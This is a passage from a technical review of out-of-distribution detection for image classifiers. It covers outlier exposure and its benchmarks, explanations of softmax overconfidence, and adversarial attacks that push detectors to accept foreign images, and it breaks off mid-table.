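| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each kind of OOD test image. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one network for all of them, so their comparison doesn't contradict the earlier results. It shows how the generator performs when users don't know what OOD inputs to expect, as is normal. The generator was also too unstable to produce Tiny ImageNet images, Places365 scenes or text.

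Real outliers also need to be varied. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to differing numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another summary of detection across thresholds. Random scores would get an AUPR of about 17% here. The classifier reached 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added almost nothing. In the main experiments, the same kind of classifier had scored 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

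The number of outlier images matters much less. The main experiments used about 1% of the 80 million images, and cutting the outliers to 50,000 made a negligible difference.

Training outliers don't have to resemble the OOD inputs to be detected. The SVHN classifier was trained with only natural images as outliers, yet its false alarm rate in a test against icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For the film review classifier, books from Project Gutenberg worked about as well as Wikipedia, with AUROCs of 90.1% and 89.3%.

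The outliers' similarity to the ID data is more important. If every outlier differs from the ID data in a trivial way such as formatting, the network can minimize the loss by learning only that cue, which doesn't help it detect OOD inputs that lack the cue. Processing the Wikipedia text to look more like the ID text improved detection significantly. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest outliers more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest OOD images and became slightly worse on noise. Including both near and distant outliers therefore seems safer than choosing only the hardest ones.

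Several later methods modify real outliers instead of generating new ones, and the gains have been small. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these methods on equal terms. Its FPR95 figures, like those from the other image benchmarks in the rest of this section, give the share of OOD images accepted. On CIFAR-10, ordinary outlier exposure accepted 13.8%. MixOE, which blends outliers with ID images, accepted 13.6%, and DivOE, which alters outliers to make them harder to detect, accepted 11.7%. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data, ordinary outlier exposure accepted 61.9%, MixOE 70.1% and DivOE 60.1%.

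### Can a handful of outliers be enough?

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, got strong results with far fewer images. Their task was anomaly detection, which has no classes to tell apart, only normal data and everything else. In the usual test, one ImageNet class is normal and the others supply the anomalies. They trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate the normal class from random photographs. With 256 of these photographs, it beat the best published methods, some of which used tens of thousands. With a single well-chosen outlier, it reached an AUROC of 79.3%.

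The tasks differ in difficulty, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that outliers must be varied. When the normal images all show one kind of thing, a few random photographs may be enough for the network to learn which features matter. Liznerski and colleagues needed more outliers for the best performance when they combined many classes into one varied normal set, which is closer to a CIFAR-10 classifier's task.

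The type of detector began to matter with fewer than 32 outliers. An ordinary two-way classifier divides its feature space with a flat boundary, so everything on the normal side counts as normal, however far it is from the normal data. The alternative detector pulls normal images towards a central point in feature space and pushes outliers away from it. Only inputs within a ball around that point then count as normal, so an unfamiliar input can fall outside in any direction. This detector did better than the classifier when outliers were very scarce or uninformative.

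Random photographs were not very informative for detecting subtle anomalies, such as a defective screw among normal screws, because they don't show what a damaged thread looks like. More such photographs would probably not help much in these cases.

### Where the method stands in 2026

OpenOOD v1.5 is a more demanding test than the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues supply fixed sets of training outliers that share no classes with the test outliers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training outliers come from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet-style pictures. For ImageNet-200, which contains 200 ImageNet classes, they come from the other 800.

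Wan and colleagues tested outlier exposure on this benchmark along with their own variant, AOE, which replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's prediction. All the networks were ResNet-18s. The table gives the percentage of near-OOD and far-OOD images accepted. LogitNorm, included for comparison, holds the length of the logit vector fixed during training and uses no outliers.

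| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 48.2 / 31.7 | 54.8 / 58.7 | 54.8 / 35.4 |
| LogitNorm | 29.3 / 13.8 | 62.9 / 53.6 | 57.8 / 25.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 19.8 / 13.1 | 30.7 / 54.8 | 52.6 / 35.2 |
| AOE | 17.4 / 10.6 | 30.1 / 46.1 | 50.8 / 33.1 |

Outlier exposure still cuts the errors by more than half on CIFAR-10, but it makes almost no difference on ImageNet-200. Its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 is 88.2%, lower than the 90.1% for plain confidence, and LogitNorm does much better without using any outliers. The large gain on Tiny ImageNet in 2018 therefore did not recur in this test, although the networks, outliers and OOD images were all different.

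AOE's modest lead over outlier exposure extends to ImageNet-200, where it is about two points. The paper's abstract gives slightly larger gains in two cases because Wan and colleagues trained AOE in two ways and quote the better result on each test, whereas the table uses one version throughout. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, where AOE gained most, learning the temperature mainly made the results more consistent. A fixed temperature of 5.5 did equally well on average, accepting 45.6% of the images, but its results had a standard deviation of 12.8 points between runs, compared with 2.3 for the learned temperature.

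Wan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against uniform targets. They derive an upper bound on the difference between the average scores of ID and OOD inputs, in terms of the top logit's lead over the runner-up. They conclude that shrinking this lead too much on outliers reduces the separation. The bound supports this conclusion only weakly. If the ID terms stay fixed and one ignores the higher-order remainder, the bound is highest when the lead is zero on every outlier, which a uniform output achieves. The harm would have to come from a side effect, such as outlier training that also shrinks the lead on ID inputs. That could well happen, but the bound doesn't show it, so the support for AOE has to come from the experiments.

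### A test on apple leaves

Most of these benchmarks use small pictures of everyday objects. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested the methods on a classifier closer to a real application, which labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures known to fool ImageNet classifiers. The OOD test images were of cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROCs.

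| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class, no outliers | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Plain confidence was worse than chance on cars and flowers, and outlier exposure made it useful. (For plain confidence on flowers, the paper's text gives 58% and its table gives 41.5%, but both figures are poor.) Much of the gain on flowers was possible without outliers. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which let all the class scores be low at once, brought the AUROC to within about three points of outlier exposure's.

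The network with an extra class for outliers detected them almost perfectly. The paper treats this result as an upper bound, arguing that knowing about the outliers from the start of training is an unrealistic advantage. That seems too strict, because outlier exposure used the same 1,600 images, also as known outliers. But the network with the extra class restarted from ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate. The difference in detection may come from the training schedule, as seemed likely in the earlier comparisons of a reject class with a uniform target.

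Training was also more sensitive to the choice of settings than on the standard benchmarks. Combining a large weight on the outlier loss with a high learning rate lowered the network's confidence on leaves as well as on outliers. Training from scratch with outliers, which had worked better than fine-tuning for Hendrycks and colleagues, did not converge stably on this dataset of about 10,000 training images.

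### Using the features instead of the output

Shen and colleagues argue that methods based on the output discard much of what the network has learned about an input. Their method, RecOE, trains on auxiliary outliers but computes its detection score from the last hidden layer.

The network scales this layer's feature vector to length one. It then tries to reconstruct the vector from two small sets of directions, each of which spans a subspace of the feature space. Training fits one subspace to the ID features and the other to the outlier features. For each subspace, the method subtracts the average feature of the matching data, projects the result onto the subspace, and takes the squared length of whatever is left over as the reconstruction error. The detection score is

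S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x)

where E_aux and E_in are the errors in the outlier subspace and the ID subspace. If an image leaves an error of 0.6 in the outlier subspace and 0.1 in the ID subspace, its score is 0.5, and the high value indicates an ID input.

The training loss adds three terms to the usual classification loss. The first makes each group of features easy to reconstruct in its own subspace, the second penalises features that are too easy to reconstruct in the opposite subspace, and the third discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. The second term matters most. Without it, the share of OOD images accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.4% to 29.2%.

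With all three parts, RecOE accepted 4.4% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on ImageNet, compared with 13.8% and 61.9% for outlier exposure. Fine-tuning took 18% longer per pass through the CIFAR-10 data.

Two of the post-hoc detectors in the ImageNet comparison, which use no outliers, did better than outlier exposure, accepting 49% and 50% of out-of-distribution inputs. They may also have been at a disadvantage, because Shen and colleagues ran them on a network with 68.7% classification accuracy, while the networks trained with outliers reached about 76%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet networks of the same design and found that detection tended to improve with accuracy up to about 76%, then declined slightly. Most of the less accurate networks in that study were adversarially trained, so the pattern may not apply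 exactly to Shen and colleagues' network.

RecOE's advantage also depends on the outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE accepted fewer OOD images than outlier exposure at the usual threshold (63.6% vs. 69.2%) but had a lower AUROC (80.8% vs. 85.8%). The main results are impressive, but it is not yet clear that feature subspaces are better in general.

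### Overlap between training and test outliers

All of these results may overstate how well the network detects unfamiliar inputs if the training outliers share classes with the test outliers. If both contain pictures of bottles, the network only has to learn that bottles are outliers, which is ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets shared classes in the first version of OpenOOD.

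As a precaution, Hendrycks and colleagues deleted from 80 Million Tiny Images every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, and removed the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K. But other pictures of the same classes could have remained. For example, the outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier could still have included photographs of pickup trucks, a CIFAR-100 class. Some of the gain in 2018 may therefore have come from training on outliers that belonged to the test classes. This overlap can't explain the whole gain, since the method also improved detection of artificial images, and the CIFAR-10 results on OpenOOD v1.5 remain good even though its outlier and test classes are separate.

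Outlier exposure may benefit from similarities between the training outliers and the test images even when their classes are separate. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100, it reduced near-OOD errors by 24 points and far-OOD errors by only 4, although near-OOD images are supposed to be harder to detect. One of the two near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers are pictures of the same type from other classes. The network may have learned to recognise that type of picture. This would also fit the 2018 result in which outlier exposure barely improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection of CIFAR-10 images, which are near-OOD but come from a different source than the training outliers.

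In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) kept training and test outliers strictly apart in a large collection of time series, such as heartbeat and motion recordings. Adding auxiliary outliers raised their near-OOD AUROC only from 93.9% to 94.1%. This is limited evidence about outlier exposure because their detector was already strong and used a different loss.

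### Learning the dataset instead of the content

A related objection is that the network may learn to recognise a dataset's general appearance rather than the content of its images. Compression, cropping and typical colours differ between collections, and any of these can separate ID images from outliers. One of the original text experiments comes close to rewarding this kind of learning, because it counted IMDB film reviews as OOD for a classifier of film reviews. A detector could succeed only by distinguishing one collection of film reviews from another.

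*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark designed to expose the problem. It labels test images as ID or OOD by what they show, regardless of which dataset they come from, so a dog from Tiny ImageNet counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The auxiliary data are unsorted and include images of the ID classes, as a collection scraped from the web would.

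Outlier exposure did badly under these conditions. On the CIFAR-10 version, its AUROC was 88.9%, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. These figures come from separate comparisons in the paper, so the exact gap is uncertain. Apart from any effect of style, a uniform target on unsorted data trains the network to be uncertain about some pictures of dogs, while the classification loss trains it to be confident about others.

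Peng and colleagues deal with this by sorting the auxiliary images during training by negative energy, where a high score means ID. Images with a high score join the labelled data under the class the network predicts, images with a low score serve as outliers, and the method discards the rest. For CIFAR-10, the cut-offs are the 90th and 30th percentiles of the same score on labelled images after 30 passes through the data. After a second round of training on the selected images, the network accepted 13.1% of OOD images, compared with 50.5% for outlier exposure. Sorting the images into two groups and discarding none gave 20.5%.

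This suggests that contamination of the outlier set can be fixed, at least when the network is good enough to recognise the ID images in it. It is less clear how much the sorting helps when the outliers it selects still differ in style from the labelled data.

### The cost in accuracy, and the missing dataset

Training on outliers causes only a small loss of classification accuracy on ordinary test images. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, fine-tuning with outliers raised the classification error from 5.16% to 5.27%, while training from scratch with them reduced it to 4.26%. Wan and colleagues found accuracy losses of 0.4 to 0.6 points on their three datasets, and the leaf classifier became very slightly more accurate. Some later versions of the method reduce accuracy more. DOE, which transforms outliers to make them harder, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 79.9%. For an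 operator whose ID images vary a lot, the drop of more than 10% that other work found on shifted images of known classes is a more serious concern.

Krumpl and colleagues point out that post-hoc detectors avoid this risk because they leave the classifier unchanged and need no outliers. This is a strong reason to try them first on ImageNet-scale data, where outlier exposure has recently done little better than plain confidence or has done worse than post-hoc scores.

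The best-known results used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020 because it contained offensive images and derogatory labels. The method doesn't depend on that collection, since 50,000 varied images worked nearly as well as the full set and later studies have used Tiny ImageNet. But researchers can't properly repeat the original CIFAR experiments, and results with other outliers are not directly comparable with them.

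A collection of everyday photographs is fairly easy to replace, but other fields may have nothing similar. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the examples of translating from a less widely spoken language and detecting machine faults from sound. A factory can record a healthy machine for as long as needed, but faults are rare, and collecting a varied set of them could take years.

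## Why can a network be confident about something unlike its training data?

A network can be wrongly confident about an unfamiliar input for three reasons. First, softmax only compares the known classes with one another, so it can assign a high probability to one class even when the input belongs to none of them. Second, far from the training data, the logits of many networks grow linearly, and so do the gaps between them, which raises confidence. Third, thousands of tiny pixel changes to any image, including one the network is rightly unsure about, can add up to a large change in the logits. Attackers mainly use these tiny changes, and outlier exposure does little to counter them.

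### Softmax only compares the known classes

Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so 99% confidence in a choice between two classes means that one logit exceeds the other by about 4.6. This can happen even when the input looks little like either class.

Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this makes confidence the wrong quantity for detection. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two. If an airplane shares some of those features with cats, the classifier may confidently label it "cat". Confidence measures how certain the label is, assuming that one of the labels is right, but a detector needs to estimate how likely the input is to have come from outside the training distribution.

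A network's confidence can be a poor guide to whether an image resembles its training data. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tried to separate such photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the AUROC was only about 60%. Networks were also about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ImageNet's own images, so detecting the textures was close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet networks, detectors using logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

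The same thing happened with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. (One of these, SNLI, has the same task and the same labels as the training data, so accepting its examples is arguably correct.)

### Features that the network never learned

Detectors that use hidden features have a similar problem, because training favours features that distinguish the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a proof for an idealised case. If all the training images are X-rays, the learned features contain no information about whether an image is an X-ray, since that doesn't help with diagnosis. The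 proof assumes that training removes all information irrelevant to the labels, but in real networks it removes only some.

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, but this improves detection slowly. To estimate how much error no detector could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both ID and OOD images. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear detector might do better with the same features. But detectors without access to OOD examples did worse than the linear classifier.

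Newer networks have not solved the problem. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's validation images, the supervised classifier with the best result used features from DINOv3, a network with seven billion parameters, and still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images.

The same argument applies to some common alternatives to confidence. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how uncertain the network's weights are. That uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs remain just as unlike the ID data. Density models estimate how common an input is among ID data, which also differs from how likely the input is to be OOD. Suppose ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally common among ID data, but 2 is about seven times as common among OOD data as among ID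 data, while −2 almost never occurs among OOD data.

### How far does this argument go?

Confidence still does much better than chance in most tests, with AUROCs between 75% and 99%, as Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. Their explanation is close to the familiarity hypothesis, but they add that an out-of-distribution input with some familiar features rarely has them in the right combination. They trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black or white pixels and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence looked like noisy digits.

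Pearce and colleagues also estimated where the remaining errors come from. Over five datasets, a score based on the softmax output had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a density model of the final features had 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax layer, and the remaining 7.4 points short of 100% to ID and OOD inputs having the same features. These results support Li and colleagues' point about missing features, but also show that confidence is a better detector than one would expect from their argument.

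Li and colleagues extend their objection to outlier exposure, because the network can still choose only among in-distribution classes. This part of their argument is less convincing, because at the optimum of the outlier exposure loss, confidence tracks a density ratio close to the quantity they ask for, although the ratio depends on the chosen outliers. In their own test, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the training photographs.

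They found the same dependence with a reject class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, could recognise bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice. Two outlier classes is very few, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues got better results with more.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to this argument by adding another source of failure, badly constructed tests. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because the supposedly foreign class was in its training data. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the network, the AUROC was 91.1%. In 19 properly constructed tests, however, a classifier given labelled OOD examples picked them out with AUROCs of 87% to 100%. No detector without such examples matched it, which left the kind of gap Li and colleagues describe.

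### Fooling images

An image can score higher for one class than for the others while barely resembling that class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that looked like static but were labelled by a digit classifier with 99.99% confidence.

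The ImageNet network was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. A version of the algorithm that produced regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. The patterns often contained a distinctive feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Many repeated that feature, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence slightly. The network seems to have relied more on local details than on the shape of the whole object.

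Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network can be confident about unfamiliar images because a classifier divides the whole space of images among its classes, so the region for a class can be much larger than the part that real examples occupy. The classifier assigns high confidence to an image deep inside such a region, however unusual the image is.

Adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class didn't help the digit classifier. After 15 rounds of retraining, with fooling images making up a quarter of the data, evolution still produced new ones that the classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because the artificial patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

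### Far from the training data

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. A network with N units has at most 2^N such patterns, so it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

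Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost any input x, the network's confidence at αx approaches 1 as the multiplier α goes to infinity. The theorem requires that no region has two identical rows in its V. Identical rows would mean that two logits differ by a constant throughout that region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. The regions are convex, so the ray can't leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the logit of class k is

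α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ is row k of V. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of every other class in proportion to α, and the softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence ever closer to 1. Two classes could tie for the largest value, but if all the rows differ, this happens only on a set of inputs with zero volume.

For example, suppose there are ten classes with equal constants aₖ, and one class's logit gains 0.5 on each of the others whenever α rises by 1. The confidence is 15% at α = 1, 94% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20. If the logits are divided by a temperature, as in ODIN, the confidence still rises this way, but it takes a larger α to reach the same level.

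Radial basis function (RBF) networks do the opposite. Their logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Every bump shrinks towards zero with distance. Far from all the training points, the logits are therefore all close to zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights αₖₗ, and let A be the largest of these sums. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if

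r² ≥ (1/γ) · log[ A / log(1 + Kε) ]

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is enough.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also found this difference in experiments for *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they gave Gaussian noise to classifiers of MNIST digits. A linear softmax classifier was more than 50% confident about 59.8% of the noise images, while an RBF network was that confident about none of them. But RBF units generalise poorly because they respond only near their centres, and the deeper RBF networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train.

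The ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a fixed range and a photograph multiplied by 1,000 is no longer a valid image. Pearce and colleagues therefore think the theorem poses no obvious problem for images, text or audio, but this may be too optimistic. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident about them, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

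### An extra class that wins far away

Training on outliers doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data, since the outliers are ordinary images too. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested this with random noise multiplied by 10,000. CIFAR-10 networks trained with outlier exposure accepted all of it as in-distribution. An ordinary reject class did better but was unreliable, accepting 20% on average over five runs, with an error bar just as large. The reject class's logit is also linear in the last region, so it isn't guaranteed to be the largest there.

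Their remedy, PreLoad, gives the extra class a logit that grows faster than the others:

z_{K+1}(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ(x)² + b, with every wᵢ > 0

Here the Gᵢ(x) are the features in the last hidden layer. The logits of the known classes are linear in these features, so the squares in the extra class's logit outgrow them when the features become large enough. If a feature has the value 10, it adds 20 to the logit of a known class with weight 2 and 10 to that of the extra class with weight 0.1. At a value of 100, it adds 200 and 1,000. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with the extra class, no known class's confidence can approach 1 as an input is scaled up, and that for ReLU networks the extra class ends up with the largest logit in almost every direction. In their tests, PreLoad rejected all the far-away noise.

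The squaring made little difference on valid images. PreLoad accepted 6.0% of OOD images for CIFAR-10, compared with 5.7% for an ordinary reject class. The proof concerns only the limit of very large inputs, so it doesn't limit the effect of a small change to an ordinary photograph.

### Many small changes add up

The logits can also change a lot without the input moving far. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model. Let dᵢ be the difference between the weights that two classes give to pixel value i. If an attacker changes every pixel value by ε, upwards where dᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative, the first class's lead grows by

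ε · Σᵢ |dᵢ| = ε · n · m

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of dᵢ. No pixel value changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with n.

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose m is 0.05 and a network's ten logits start out equal, so its confidence is 10%. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise one class's lead by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.05, or about 4.82. This raises the confidence to e^4.82 / (e^4.82 + 9), or 93%.

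| Perturbation budget | Lead over each other class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1/255 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 2/255 | 1.20 | 27% |
| 4/255 | 2.41 | 55% |
| 8/255 | 4.82 | 93% |

With only the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit and the same weights, the largest budget would give 28%.

The direction of the changes is crucial. If each pixel value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel. If every dᵢ had a magnitude of 0.05, the lead would typically change by about 0.09, which is 55 times less.

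The example's simplifications mostly favour the attacker. One perturbation raises the chosen class's lead over all nine rivals by the full amount, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights. The example also allows pixel values outside the valid range, so a white pixel could become even brighter. The value of m is only an illustration, and real networks aren't linear.

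The calculation is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish threes from sevens. Changing the images in this way, with a large budget of 0.25, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because ReLU and similar activations make them behave almost linearly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this explanation as generally accepted at the time, but proposes a geometric one instead.

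Later evidence for the linear explanation is mixed. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports experiments that support it, but notes that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed exactly how networks behave along the line from an image to its altered version. The line crossed many linear regions, significantly more than a line in a random direction did. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250%. The linear model therefore explains how small changes can be enough, but it can't reliably predict how far they will raise a deep network's confidence. An attacker doesn't need the network to be linear, because they can recompute the gradient after each small step.

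### Outliers and their neighbours

Outlier exposure aims for equal logits on outliers, like the ten in the example. The loss on that outlier is already at its minimum, whatever the weights are, yet a change of 8/255 raises the confidence to 93%. The loss depends on the network's output at the outlier, not on how quickly the output changes around it.

Low confidence extends some way beyond the training outliers, or the method wouldn't work on new images. But the network learns from photographs how photographs differ from one another, while an attacker's changes follow the network's gradient. Sampling can't cover these changes either. A typical fine-tuning run processes about a million outliers, but a single image stored with 256 levels per pixel value can have up to 17^3,072 versions if each value can change by at most 8/255. That number has nearly 3,800 digits.

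Adding random noise to the training images doesn't solve this, since random changes hardly move the logits. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, the networks misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked digits, about the same as the 89% for an ordinary network.

They also ran a simple version of the experiment with outliers, training a network on Gaussian noise. The network no longer gave confident labels to new noise images, but one gradient step from a noise image could still fool it. Hein and colleagues had the same problem with most of the networks they trained on smoothed noise. Using photographs as outliers changes the attacker's starting points, but the loss still does not constrain the slope around them.

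## How does an attacker raise confidence, and how far do detectors fall?

To get a foreign image past a confidence check, an attacker needs a small change to the pixels that lifts the confidence above the threshold. This is an outlier attack. It starts from an OOD image x and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise S(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where S is the detection score and ε is the perturbation budget. The altered image must also be valid, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. Against plain confidence, the attack makes the network as sure as possible that the image shows one of the known classes. It doesn't matter which one.

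An inlier attack instead starts from an ID image and minimises S, so that the detector wrongly rejects an image the classifier could have labelled. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a driving example of each attack. In the outlier attack, the detector accepts an altered picture of a mailbox and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In the inlier attack, the detector rejects an altered image of a real stop sign and the car fails to take the correct action.

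Both attacks target the detector. An ordinary adversarial attack instead alters an ID image so that the classifier mislabels it, regardless of the effect on the detection score.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can test every perturbation, so attackers usually search for a good one with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats three operations:

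1. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, its sign shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the score.
2. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the score.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set, by moving any pixel value that has left the budget or the valid range to the nearest allowed value.

In symbols, each round replaces δ with

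Π[ δ + α · sign(∇S(x + δ)) ]

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. ("Descent" refers to lowering a loss, and raising the score is the same as lowering its negative.)

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8, and the step size is 2. Four upward steps bring the pixel to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, in which case it moves down. A pixel that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale.

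The house number from the first worked example had a confidence of 41%, below the threshold of 70%. If each step raised its top logit by 0.5 and left the other logits alone, its confidence would rise to 53%, 65% and then 76%, and the detector would accept it after three steps.

Attacks differ in the quantity they optimise. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, follow the gradient of the detection score itself. For an OOD image, Chen and colleagues lower the entropy of the output, which concentrates the probability on a few classes and eventually on one. For an ID image, they lower the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, the same loss that outlier exposure minimises on outliers, but they do so by changing the image's pixels instead of the network's weights. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better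 the Devil you Know*, choose a class at random and raise its probability. This is harder than raising confidence in whichever class is easiest, so their success rates probably understate what an outlier attack can do.

A one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the whole budget at once. This would be enough if networks were linear, but they are not, so FGSM is weaker than PGD. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises against relying on it in tests.

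PGD can also fail to find a perturbation that exists, so Chen and colleagues point out that their attacks give only a lower bound on a detector's worst-case error. A detector that withstands one attack therefore isn't necessarily secure. The risk of a failed search is greatest where the network's output is flat, since a zero gradient gives the search no direction. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports that PGD very often got stuck in this way on digit classifiers trained to have provably low confidence around outliers. Outlier attacks can be harder than ordinary adversarial attacks for this reason.

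### What the attacker knows

PGD needs gradients, and computing them normally requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and knows about any defence. An attacker with only query access can submit images and read the output probabilities, but has to estimate the gradient from them, which takes many queries.

Most published tests assume white-box access. Sehwag and colleagues follow the usual advice to test defences this way, because a defence that passes other tests may work only while its details stay secret.

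### Confidence after an attack

Sehwag and colleagues found that attacking OOD images raised CIFAR-10 networks' mean confidence on them from 0.53 to 1.00, slightly above the mean of 0.99 for unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

They then tested two detectors: ODIN and a classifier trained with generated outliers, the 2017 method that preceded outlier exposure. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ID images. The table gives the percentage of attacked OOD images that each detector accepted. VOC12 is a collection of everyday photographs.

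| Source of OOD images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Generated outliers, 8/255 | Generated outliers, 16/255 |
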